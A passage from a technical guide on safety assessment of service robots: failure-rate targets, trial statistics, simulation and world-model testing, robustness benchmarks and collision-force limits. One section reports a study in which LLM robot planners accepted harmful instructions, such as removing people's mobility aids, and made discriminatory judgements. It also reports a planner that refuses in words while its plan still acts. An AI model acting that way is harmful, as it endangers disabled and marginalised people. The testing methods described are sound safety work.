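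A systematic list helps with this, but it grows quickly. Five kinds of person, four directions of approach, three levels of lighting and three levels of crowding already make 180 combinations, and none of them includes the mirror. The engineer could find the mirror by walking the route with the robot's cameras before opening time. The developer cannot show that no unknown, unsafe situations remain, and can only estimate how often the robot will encounter one.

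### How often a safety function may fail

A property such as "the host stops in time" will sometimes fail, so the restaurant has to decide how often it can tolerate that. Suppose the restaurant and the museum both aim for less than one serious injury per million hours of operation. At that limit, a single host would seriously injure someone about once in 286 years, but a chain with 1,000 hosts would have three or four serious injuries a year, which its customers might not accept. Calculation can't determine the right limit, but one has to be chosen before anyone can judge whether a test was long enough.

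For the parts of a machine that carry out a safety function, such as an emergency stop, engineers use the dangerous failure rate, the expected number of dangerous failures of that function per hour of operation. ISO 13849-1 divides these rates into five performance levels. The bands here follow Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average hours per dangerous failure |
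|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 to 333,000 |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 333,000 to 1 million |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 million to 10 million |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 10 million to 100 million |

To find the level a function needs, the designer considers how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can get out of the way. On the chart that Certifico reproduces, serious injury and frequent exposure lead to level d if people can sometimes avoid the harm and to level e if they hardly can. Most guests can step out of the host's way, but a toddler in a high chair can't. If the restaurant keeps high chairs two metres away from the host's route, level d is defensible for the stop function. This change to the operating conditions makes the permitted failure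 rate ten times higher. If a standard for that kind of machine sets the level, as the draft of ISO 13482 does for some functions of service robots, the designer uses that level instead.

A dangerous failure doesn't always cause an injury. For example, the host's stop function could fail at closing time, with nobody in the aisle. The rate also covers only breakdowns, not misjudgements, which matter more for robots with learned software. Suppose the host relies on a neural network to recognise people, 20 people an hour step into its path, and the network misses one in 10,000. That makes 0.002 misses an hour, 2,000 times the upper limit for level d, even if every circuit works perfectly. If only one miss in a hundred caused a serious injury, the rate of serious injuries would still be twenty times the restaurant's target.

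ISO 13849-1 offers little help here because, as DGUV points out, its software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives more precise formulas for the failure rate, but calculating circuit failures more precisely doesn't reduce the number of people the network misses. An assessor who sees "performance level d" on a data sheet should therefore check whether the function relies on a learned network to trigger it.

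### From ground risk and air risk to demands on a drone

Aviation authorities assess drone operations with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which starts from the harm to people outside the operation and works back to what the operator has to prove. An international group of aviation authorities produced the current version, 2.5, and the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, adapted it for Europe in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The European edition sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, on a par with crewed aviation. It allows one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

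The reasoning about the ground comes down to one equation:

$$\text{deaths per hour} = \text{losses of control per hour} \times \text{deaths per loss of control}$$

If one loss of control in a thousand killed somebody, the target would allow one loss of control per thousand flight hours. Over a denser crowd, where one in a hundred might kill, it would allow only one per 10,000 hours. Operators look up a ground risk class from the drone's size and top speed and the number of people per square kilometre, so they don't have to measure these rates directly. Each higher class represents roughly ten times the risk.

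The museum can make this calculation whether or not the law requires it indoors. Twenty visitors in 200 square metres is equivalent to 100,000 people per square kilometre, which puts even a drone less than a metre across in class 7, the highest that SORA allows. EASA exempts most flights by drones of up to 250 grams from this scale, but the museum's drone weighs four times that. Flying slowly doesn't lower the class either, because the table uses the highest speed the drone can be commanded to reach, and a drone out of control may exceed a set speed limit.

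The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to d, for the busiest airspace. A gallery belongs in class a. The operator combines the ground and air classes into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI. Ground class 7 leads to level VI, at which the operator must meet all 17 of SORA's safety objectives to the highest standard and use a drone with an EASA type certificate. At level I, only eight of the objectives require any proof, and the operator's own declaration is generally enough. Operators also have to show that an out-of-control drone won't fly into neighbouring areas, which the museum's walls prevent.

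The museum can lower its level in several ways. If it could prove to the highest standard that the drone does little harm when it hits someone, the ground class would fall by two, to 5, and the SAIL to IV. A good cage with weak evidence would reduce the ground class by less, because EASA rates each measure by its effect or the evidence for it, whichever is lower. It would be easier to run tours after closing time, only with people who have explicitly agreed to take part. With the same drone and room, the ground class would then be 1 and the SAIL would be I.

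Class 7 seems too strict for a caged drone that flies just above people's heads, and EASA lets operators argue for a different class. In other respects, SORA is too lenient for a museum. It counts only deaths, which leaves out eye injuries, and its target covers only people who aren't involved in the flight. The visitor who follows the drone towards the staircase is most at risk, but the target excludes them because they have agreed to take part. The museum therefore also needs its own target for serious injuries that includes the people it guides.

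### Conditions that nobody checks

One of the host's operating conditions is a dry floor, but its cameras may not be able to tell wet tiles from dry ones. If a guest spills a drink, the host may walk into the puddle just as it would walk on dry tiles. The drone can't reliably check its limit of 20 visitors either, because its camera captures only the people in front of it. Even at SAIL I, one of SORA's safety objectives is that environmental conditions should be "defined and measurable". For each condition, the engineer should write down who or what checks it, and how often. The frequency matters because the crane in Arizona went up between two checks. A counter at the gallery door could enforce the visitor limit. For the floor, it may be simpler to repeat the push test on wet tiles and, if the host passes, drop the condition.

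Staff can check conditions only if they know them. The restaurant may train everyone when the host arrives, but if half the staff leave each year, only a quarter of them will still be there after two years. A new waiter who finds the host in the way may move a high chair next to its route without knowing that the choice of level d depended on the distance between them. A line on the floor would help the waiter more than a page in the manual. Better still, the host could require someone to confirm the few conditions it can't sense before it starts.

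Other hazards appear only after people have got used to the robot. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of cleaning robots at an airport, discusses how a robot's sudden stop can make people nearby halt suddenly too, and warns that robots may be good enough to avoid collisions but not to fit smoothly into public space. In the restaurant, waiters might learn that guests make way for the host and start to walk close behind it with full trays. They will then run into the host more often if it is better at stopping for guests. In the museum, a visitor who has come to trust the drone might leave a white cane folded and not have it ready to feel for the stairs if the drone lost its position.

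An engineer is more likely to find warnings in the literature about collisions and falls than about changes like these. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies, most of which concentrate on physical safety, with fewer on social questions. To detect such changes, a developer could film the aisle in the first week and again after two months, and compare how closely the waiters follow the host. If the gap has shrunk from two metres to half a metre, the stopping test needs a second person walking behind the robot with a tray.

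## Estimating behaviour from trials and simulation

Suppose a tester steps in front of the restaurant's humanoid host ten times, and each time it stops at least 20 centimetres away. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a host that kept that distance only three times in four would still pass all ten trials about 6% of the time.

### What a run of successes proves

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a test result reasonably well. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For $s$ successes and $f$ failures in $n$ independent trials, Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, uses the Wilson interval, whose two ends are

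$$\frac{s + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{s f}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

After ten successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from $10/(10+1.96^2)$, or 0.72, to 1, so the host might still walk into more than one person in four. A stricter calculation puts the lower end at 0.69.

Many researchers stop after ten trials per task or condition. Abuelsamen surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands, of which 89 describe tests on a real robot. Nineteen of those don't report the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is ten.

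A safety assessor usually cares more about failures than successes, and hopes to see none. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. After 50, it could be as high as 5.8%. To get this limit below one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 clean trials. Engineers approximate the limit by dividing three by the number of clean trials, which they call the rule of three.

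The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. The restaurant set a limit of one serious injury per million hours. To show with 95% confidence that the host meets this limit, the restaurant would need about three million hours without a serious injury. Demonstrating a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would take just as long. One host working 3,500 hours a year would need 857 years. A chain with 1,000 hosts could finish in about ten months, but during that time its guests would face a risk of injury not yet shown to be within the limit.

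A robot that is safe enough will still often fail such a test. If the host's true injury rate were half the limit, it would have a 22% chance of completing three million hours without an injury. A single injury raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Testers need fewer hours if they count a more frequent event that precedes injury. Suppose again that 20 people an hour step into the host's path, and that one in a hundred people the network misses is seriously injured. The host then meets the limit if the network misses no more than five people in a million. Showing that takes 600,000 encounters without a miss, or 10,000 hours at one encounter a minute. This is 300 times quicker than waiting for injuries, but it covers only one way of getting hurt, and testers need separate evidence for the figure of one in a hundred.

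### Telling two policies apart

Developers more often want to know whether a new policy is better than the old one. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. With that many trials, developers would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time, and would wrongly find a difference between two equally good policies 5% of the time.

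*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) uses a pancake-making task to show that a few trials may not be enough to tell which of two policies is better. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%), but the two could still have been equally good. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, that was no longer plausible.

Running both policies from the same starting positions reduces the number of trials needed, because only the positions where one succeeds and the other fails help to decide between them. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs, or 114 trials, can distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one if the policies' outcomes differ at 30% of the positions. Without matching, each policy would need 93 trials, for a total of 186.

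### The Toyota Research Institute's protocol

The Toyota Research Institute uses matched trials to evaluate large behaviour models, which are single networks trained on many robot tasks. Its protocol, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), uses 50 starting conditions on real robots and 200 in simulation for every task. The two-armed robots work at a table on tasks such as turning a mug upright or slicing an apple.

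In hardware trials, an evaluator sets up one starting condition and runs every policy from it in random order, without knowing which policy is in control. The evaluator puts each object back in the right place using an image of the intended scene laid over the live camera view, and then answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot dropped the apple. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of cases, and with the answers to individual questions in about 6%.

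Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing 60% with 80%, but they would make it impossible to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, because 10,000 runs would contain about 230 disputed verdicts and only ten real failures. Fifty runs are also too few for a safety claim, since a host that stopped correctly in all 50 might still walk into one person in 17.

The protocol uncovered behaviour that a small demonstration could easily have missed. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, one policy stayed in its starting pose throughout 89 of 200 runs. It didn't freeze when the researchers changed the lighting and other aspects of the scene, so a tester who ran only those supposedly harder conditions would have missed the problem.

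In two tasks, one involving a mug and the other putting a kiwi in the middle of a table, the policies did better on real robots than in simulation. The researchers suspect that the gap in the mug task came from the simulator's time limit, which ended runs that a human evaluator would have allowed to finish. When they cut off the real runs at the same point, the success rate dropped to a level similar to that in simulation. They had no explanation for the gap in the kiwi task.

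### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A large difference between two policies may be obvious long before the fiftieth run. But a tester can't simply recalculate an ordinary confidence interval after every trial and stop as soon as the result looks convincing, because each extra look is another opportunity to be fooled by chance. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a test called N-SCORE that allows the tester to look after every pair of trials:

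1. The tester starts with an evidence score of 1 and chooses an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better, such as 5%.
2. The tester runs the old and new policies once each and grades both runs from 0 to 1.
3. The tester multiplies the evidence score by $1 + \xi(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$. Here $r$ is a run's grade, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen before the pair of runs.
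4. If the score reaches $1/0.05 = 20$, the tester stops and declares the new policy better. Otherwise the trials continue until the budget runs out.

Suppose $\xi$ is 0.5 and every grade is either 0 or 1. A pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins without a loss bring the score to 25.6 and end the test. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty.

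Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to Toyota's data on five simulated and five real tasks. To compare two policies, the fixed protocol used 2,000 simulated runs and 500 real ones, while N-SCORE needed 598 and 286. Much of the reduction came from grading partial progress, since the best sequential test that recorded only success or failure needed 1,280 and 376. Such a test gives a robot that completes 90% of a task the same score as one that never moves.

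Early stopping doesn't help with rare failures, because showing that fewer than one run in a thousand fails still takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Automation helps more. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system that resets the scene and scores the runs by itself. One of its test cells completed about 850 runs of a drawer task in a day with three human interventions, so it could do 3,000 in four days, though all of them would involve the same drawer.

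### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulated runs cost little but can be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and in 47 of 50 on the real arm. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to measure and correct such errors. Their method, SureSim, copies each real trial in the simulator, runs many further scenes in simulation only, and combines the results:

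$$\text{estimated real success} = \text{simulated average} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) over the pairs}.$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of 60 real trials and in 80% of their simulated copies. The simulator overestimates the success rate by ten percentage points. If the robot succeeds in 78% of 1,000 further simulated scenes, subtracting those ten points gives a corrected estimate of 68%. SureSim makes this correction and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in it.

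In one experiment, researchers tested a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate with other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations, the 90% interval shrank from 18.7 percentage points to 16. Testing on hardware alone would have needed over 25% more effort to get an interval that narrow. For a second policy, where real and simulated results matched less closely, the saving was a little over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the results no longer matched and the simulations saved no effort.

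More simulation can't overcome this limit. Extra scenes make the simulated average more precise, but the correction still depends on 60 real trials. In one check, the researchers gained almost nothing by going from 5,000 simulated runs to 50,000. The method helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. A developer can check that with a few dozen pairs of real and simulated trials before paying someone to model an entire restaurant.

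Simulators are better at ranking policies than at predicting their success rates. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboLab* that their simulator ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, a blind comparison on real robots at several institutions. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so an exact match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The restaurant still couldn't learn from a correct ranking how often a robot running the best policy would walk into someone.

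### Searching for rare failures

If a failure happens once in a million runs, random testing will probably miss it. Falsification looks for it deliberately. Take the museum drone, which must never guide its visitor within one metre of the top step. The tester turns this property into a number, the safety margin:

$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 1,$$

where $d(t)$ is the visitor's distance from the step in metres at time $t$. A negative margin means that the drone has broken the rule. The search then works like this:

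1. The tester chooses what may vary, such as the visitor's walking speed, the sunlight in the gallery and the error in the drone's estimated position, and sets a range for each.
2. The simulator runs the tour under some combination of these conditions and calculates the margin.
3. An optimisation program picks new combinations, concentrating on those similar to the runs with the smallest margins.
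4. The search ends when a margin turns negative or the computing budget runs out.

Low sun reduced the distance to spare from 80 centimetres to 30, and a fast walker reduced it to 10. The program can follow these changes in the margin, whereas a pass-or-fail score would give it nothing to follow until the first failure.

Falsification may return absurd failures, such as a position error that stays at its maximum in the worst direction for a full minute. Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures instead. At each moment of the simulated tour, a second program chooses the next disturbance. It earns a large reward if the drone fails and loses points for every improbable disturbance it uses. If the tour ends safely, it also loses points according to how far the visitor stayed from the danger zone. Over many tours, the program learns to look for

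$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{such that the tour ends in a failure},$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$. Suppose the drone gets too close to the stairs when its position errors over three moments add up to six units, and each error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Three errors of two units are about 160,000 times as likely as one error of six followed by two of zero. The engineer should therefore worry more about a slow drift than about a sudden jump, and a filter that rejects only sudden jumps would not help.

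Neither search measures how often the drone will fail in the museum. A hundred failures found by an optimiser may all be versions of one unlikely event, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist. A tester who knows how much more often each disturbance occurs in the simulator than it would in the museum can reweight the failures, so that one under conditions 1,000 times more common in the simulator counts as a thousandth of a failure. Developers of self-driving cars have estimated risk this way, but Badithela and colleagues point out that the real distribution of situations is hard to model, which can bias the result.

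The simulator also has to predict individual runs correctly, which is harder than predicting an average. Badithela and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to predict the real outcome from one specific starting condition, partly because the same robot may succeed on one run and fail on another from what looks like the same position. The tester should therefore replay each discovered failure many times on the real drone, using a padded dummy in place of the visitor and a line on the floor in place of the stairs. If the drone never crosses the line, the simulator may be wrong.

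### Testing inside a learned world model

Building a simulator by hand takes a lot of work, especially for wet floors, soft clothes and crowds. Developers can instead use a learned world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change in response to a robot's action, often as video. To test a policy, the developer supplies a starting image. The policy chooses a movement, the world model generates the next images, and the policy responds to those. A person or another network then judges from the finished video whether the robot succeeded.

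Gao and colleagues describe the largest of several comparisons with reality, using a version of Google's video model Veo. Its developers compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real runs by eight versions of a policy on five two-armed tasks, and also used it to look for safety violations. Another world model, Ctrl-World, agreed with real tests on how well policies followed instructions, but underestimated how often they completed the task because it got contact and movement wrong. World models can also make the opposite mistake and show a physically impossible action succeeding. These comparisons support conclusions about which policy is better, but they don't show that any single predicted run is reliable.

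The network that scores the videos also makes errors. Gao and colleagues report that one such network had a balanced accuracy of 99% on the first-person videos it was trained on and 62% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. A world model is probably least reliable for the events an assessor most needs to see, such as a robot knocking over a toddler, because few training videos show them. Assessors can still use it to find ideas for real tests with little effort, such as a camera angle or an arrangement of chairs that seems to cause the policy to make mistakes.

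### Changing the light, the camera and the wording

A robot that does well in its usual surroundings may depend on details that nobody noticed. Robustness benchmarks test for this by changing those details. Many are based on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks on which several vision-language-action models succeed more than 90% of the time. Gao and colleagues summarise two modified versions. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera reduced the success rate of one model, which used only an external camera view, from 95.3% to 16.8%. In LIBERO-PRO, changing the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings reduced the success rate of models that had scored above 90% to zero. Some of these models repeated their earlier motions, which suggests that they had memorised them.

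Those models had been trained in nearly the same simulated scenes as those in the original test. Yang and colleagues avoided this overlap by testing models trained only on data from real robots. They varied two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table gives success rates for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, and π0-FAST, an earlier related model.

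| What changed | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Dim light | 90% | 70% |
| Background | 85% | 70% |
| Objects moved by up to 10 cm | 95% | 55% |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% |
| Outside camera moved | 85% | 45% |
| Camera on the robot's wrist moved | 60% | 25% |

For robot arms like these, a knock to the wrist camera would affect performance more than a new light bulb. However, an older model, π0, never succeeded under moving shadows or overexposed light. Small differences between rows mean little, because with ten runs per task a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. Abuelsamen calculates that a tester needs about 101 runs in each condition to show reliably that a change has reduced success from 50% to 30%.

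According to Gao and colleagues, the success rates of five models in a benchmark called THE COLOSSEUM fell by 30% to 50% under single changes and by at least 75% when all the changes were combined. A restaurant on a Friday evening is darker and fuller than at noon, and someone may have bumped the camera. Tests that change one condition at a time will therefore overstate how dependable the host is on its busiest night.

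Results seem to conflict on how much the wording of instructions matters. In RoboLab's full set of 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded 28.0% of the time with the standard instructions and 15.3% with vaguer ones. Models in LIBERO-Plus hardly reacted to changes in wording, but further experiments suggested that they often ignored the instruction altogether. A model can do this and still succeed when the scene makes the task obvious. Another audit found that a small model that could not read language came close to the best LIBERO scores. A tester can detect this problem by changing the request while keeping the scene the same. If a host robot leads a guest to a table after both "show me to a table" and "wait here", its success on the first request is weak evidence that it understands language.

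### Ordinary requests with harmful results

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a request into steps for other software to carry out. A planner can interpret a request correctly and still cause harm. Suppose a manager tells a robot host to clear the crutches from beside table four. The request is worded ordinarily, but carrying it out would leave a guest unable to walk to the toilet or the fire exit. A benchmark that checks only whether the crutches are gone would record a success.

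*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, reports tests in which language models accepted some dangerous instructions, including ones to take away people's mobility aids. The models also made discriminatory judgements, such as labelling people described as "mute" untrustworthy but not people described as "able-bodied". Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results don't show how a current planner will behave, but assessors can still use the same tests.

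The tester can check for discrimination by giving the planner pairs of requests that differ only in how they describe a person. If the host offers one guest a window table and another, who differs only in nationality, a table by the kitchen, the pair is evidence of discrimination. The tester needs many pairs and several phrasings, because a single difference may come from randomness in the model's output. The tester can check for unsafe compliance by mixing harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as a request to bring a guest their crutches. A planner that refuses both kinds would pass a test made up only of harmful requests, even though it would leave the guest without crutches.

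By the rule of three, a planner that handles 60 different harmful requests correctly may still mishandle 5% of similar ones. The tester should also run the plan on the rest of the robot, in simulation or with a dummy. A planner may refuse in words while its step list sends the arm towards the crutches. A safe plan can also become dangerous if the arm picks up the wrong object.

### Shared causes, new conditions and unrecorded harm

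Repeating a trial adds less information when the outcomes have a common cause. Suppose 50 children each step in front of the host 20 times, and it stops every time. If these were 1,000 independent trials, the failure rate could plausibly be at most 0.3%. But if the host either always recognises a particular child or never does, the 20 repeats add nothing, and there are only 50 independent trials. The failure rate could then plausibly be as high as about 6%, so the tester would learn more from one trial each with 1,000 children.

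*HandsOn* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot hands, estimates one policy's success rate at 28.0% to 30.1% when it accounts only for the randomness of individual runs, and at 22.8% to 36.0% when it also accounts for the choice of tasks. More runs of the same tasks would narrow the first range but hardly change the second.

No number of trials protects against distribution shift, because a confidence interval applies only to the conditions in which the trials were run. A host robot that passes 3,000 tests on weekday afternoons may never have been tested with a guest in a carnival costume. The robot itself can also cause the shift. Gao and colleagues report that one way of compressing OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, reduced its success rate on real robots from 71.3% to 58.1%, apparently because the compressed version ran more slowly. With 80 runs of each version, that drop could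 still be due to chance. Even so, it is a good reason to test the robot with the computer and software it will use in service, and to ask which earlier results still apply after an update.

Even a perfectly measured success rate may be a poor guide to harm. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots learning from video, counts a run as successful if the robot reaches its goal even briefly. A robot that lifted a cup and then dropped it would pass. Yang and colleagues describe a run that counted as a success even though the robot dropped a milk jug too early, so that it missed the bin, and put an orange in the bin by mistake. A time limit can also distort the score by favouring speed. In *HandsOn*, 12 of 28 pairs of policies changed places in the ranking when the designers allowed three times as long for each task. The slower policy of a pair might be the better choice around people.

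Failure scores can treat harmless and harmful failures alike. A host robot that freezes in an empty aisle and one that knocks a guest over both get zero for failing to reach the table. Testers should therefore record every contact, its force, the smallest distance to each person and any help from staff, whether or not the robot finished its task. If 300 varied trials produce no contact above a chosen force, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such contacts in similar trials. At 20 encounters an hour, that could still mean one such contact every five hours.

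## Limiting harm through mass, speed, force and distance

Even after 300 trials without a hard contact, hard contacts could still happen as often as once every five hours, so the restaurant also has to make sure that contacts do little damage. A light robot with slow motors and soft covers hits gently whatever commands its policy outputs.

A limit of this kind is only as dependable as whatever enforces it. AgiBot's *Robot Specifications* recommends a speed of at most 0.8 metres a second for daily use of the X2, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall, but lists a top speed of 1.8 metres a second. The robot has about five times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed, so an assessor has to use that figure unless separate hardware keeps the robot within the lower limit. Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute, found a Bluetooth flaw, since repaired, that let attackers take complete control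 of Unitree's G1 humanoid. They might have been able to switch off a speed limit set in the robot's software, although they could not have removed its padding.

### How fast an arm may hit a chest

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO carried these limits unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025. They derive the permitted speed by treating a collision as two masses with a spring between them:

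1. Part of a robot, with mass $m_R$, moves at speed $v$ towards a body part with mass $m_H$. The body's soft tissue acts as a spring of stiffness $k$.
2. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then it has absorbed the energy $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$, where $\mu = m_R m_H/(m_R+m_H)$ is called the reduced mass.
3. A spring under a force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/2k$.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ as the highest permitted force, gives the highest permitted speed:

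$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}.$$

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists a permitted force of 140 newtons for the chest, with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms. ISO doubles the permitted force for a hit that lasts less than half a second and doesn't trap the person, except on the skull and face. It calculates the robot's mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of anything the robot is carrying.

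Suppose the restaurant host's arm weighs 3 kilograms and its hand is empty, so $m_R$ is 1.5 kilograms and $\mu$ is 1.45. The arm may then hit a chest at up to

$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{1.45 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 1.5 \text{ metres a second.}$$

The arm's mass is an assumption, because AgiBot lists the X2's total mass and arm length but not the mass of each arm. An assessor would have to ask AgiBot for the figure or remove an arm and weigh it.

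The permitted speed depends heavily on which part of the body the arm hits, and on whether that part can move away. If it is trapped against a wall or a table, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating its mass as infinite and using the lower, undoubled force. The same arm then has these limits, in metres a second:

| Body part | Free to move away | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.47 | 0.72 |
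| Hand or fingers | 1.56 | 0.42 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.19 |

ISO's method lowers the permitted force for a trapped hand but still calculates the speed as if the hand could recoil. This would allow 0.78 metres a second, almost twice the stricter figure. The stricter figure is the sensible choice in a restaurant, where guests rest their hands on tables.

A robot that can't tell what it is about to hit has to assume it will hit a face. The host is 1.3 metres tall, so its hands move at about the height of a seated guest's head. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simpler rule in the final draft of ISO 10218-2, which treated any contact below 0.25 metres a second as safe in a reduced-speed mode. That speed is slightly too fast for contact between the host's arm and a face. For the heavier industrial arm that Zanella and colleagues analysed,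 the formula permits only 0.15 metres a second.

### Forces measured on a real humanoid

Measurements on a similar robot show that the formula can lead a developer to underestimate the force of a faster strike. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025) reports tests in which a 35-kilogram Unitree G1 hit a force sensor. When its hand swung down about 30 centimetres in 0.7 seconds, the peak force averaged 190 newtons. When it made the same movement in half the time, the force was about 500 newtons, well above the 280 newtons that ISO permits for a brief hit on a hand. In the formula, force is proportional to speed, so a developer who had measured only the slow strike would have predicted 380 newtons for the fast one. The hand's speed at contact may have more than doubled, or more of the robot's body may have moved with it.

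For a walking robot, the formula instead overestimates the force. The G1 produced up to 530 newtons when it walked into the sensor at about one metre a second. With half the robot's mass and the stiffness of the sensor's spring, the formula would give more than 1,100 newtons, assuming the sensor stayed in place. The robot's joints and shell probably gave way and absorbed some of the impact.

The sensor's spring was three times as stiff as a chest, and force grows with the square root of stiffness. At the host's walking speed of 0.8 metres a second, 530 newtons on the sensor corresponds to roughly 245 newtons on a chest, just within the limit of 280. A face is as stiff as the sensor, and its limit is only 65 newtons. If the head couldn't move away, a robot like the G1 could walk no faster than about 12 centimetres a second without exceeding that limit.

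Soft covers allow higher speeds. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests of industrial arms with a soft skin that detects pressure. With the skin wired to the emergency stop, an arm could move at 0.45 metres a second where it might trap someone, compared with 0.13 under ISO's method. Much of that gain depends on the arm stopping at once, which a humanoid can't always do without falling over.

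### Keeping a distance in a narrow aisle

A robot can also avoid contact by stopping before anyone can reach it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) sets out the method in ISO/TS 15066 for finding how much room this takes. Written out, the protective separation distance is

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z.$$

The first term is how far a person walks at speed $v_h$ while the robot reacts ($T_r$) and brakes ($T_s$). The second is how far the robot travels at speed $v_r$ before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ is the error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

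Suppose the host reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs half a second and 20 centimetres to stop from 0.8 metres a second, with another 20 centimetres for $C$ and $Z$ together. The standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second unless the robot measures their speed. In metres, the host needs

$$S = 0.96 + 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 1.44.$$

If the host is 45 centimetres wide and walks down the middle of a 1.5-metre aisle, it has about 52 centimetres on each side. It would have to stop at the first occupied table unless it slowed down so that it could stop sooner. With the same brakes, it could go no faster than 14 centimetres a second, so a 15-metre walk to a table would take almost two minutes instead of 19 seconds. It would have to stand still whenever anyone came within 36 centimetres.

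Two-thirds of the 1.44 metres comes from the assumption that a guest might walk straight at the robot. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a speed of 0.8 metres a second for people at a small shared workstation. Using that speed for seated guests would let the robot pass them at 35 centimetres a second. But the robot would then need to recognise reliably who is seated and who is getting up, so it would again depend on learned perception.

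Faster braking would help more, and fixed arms have an advantage here. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of only 24 centimetres for an arm that stops in a tenth of a second, before adding $C$ and the error in the person's position. A two-legged robot that braked that hard might fall forward onto the person.

The X2 presents the same conflict. In its manual, AgiBot tells users to keep people out of a circle with a radius of at least one metre around the robot, which is impossible in a 1.5-metre aisle. Yet according to Funduinoshop's *X2 Datasheet*, a reseller's copy, the robot can turn in a channel 90 centimetres wide, so it easily fits into spaces too narrow for the clearance AgiBot advises. The robot that danced into a table in Cupertino appears to have been an X2, according to The American Bazaar.

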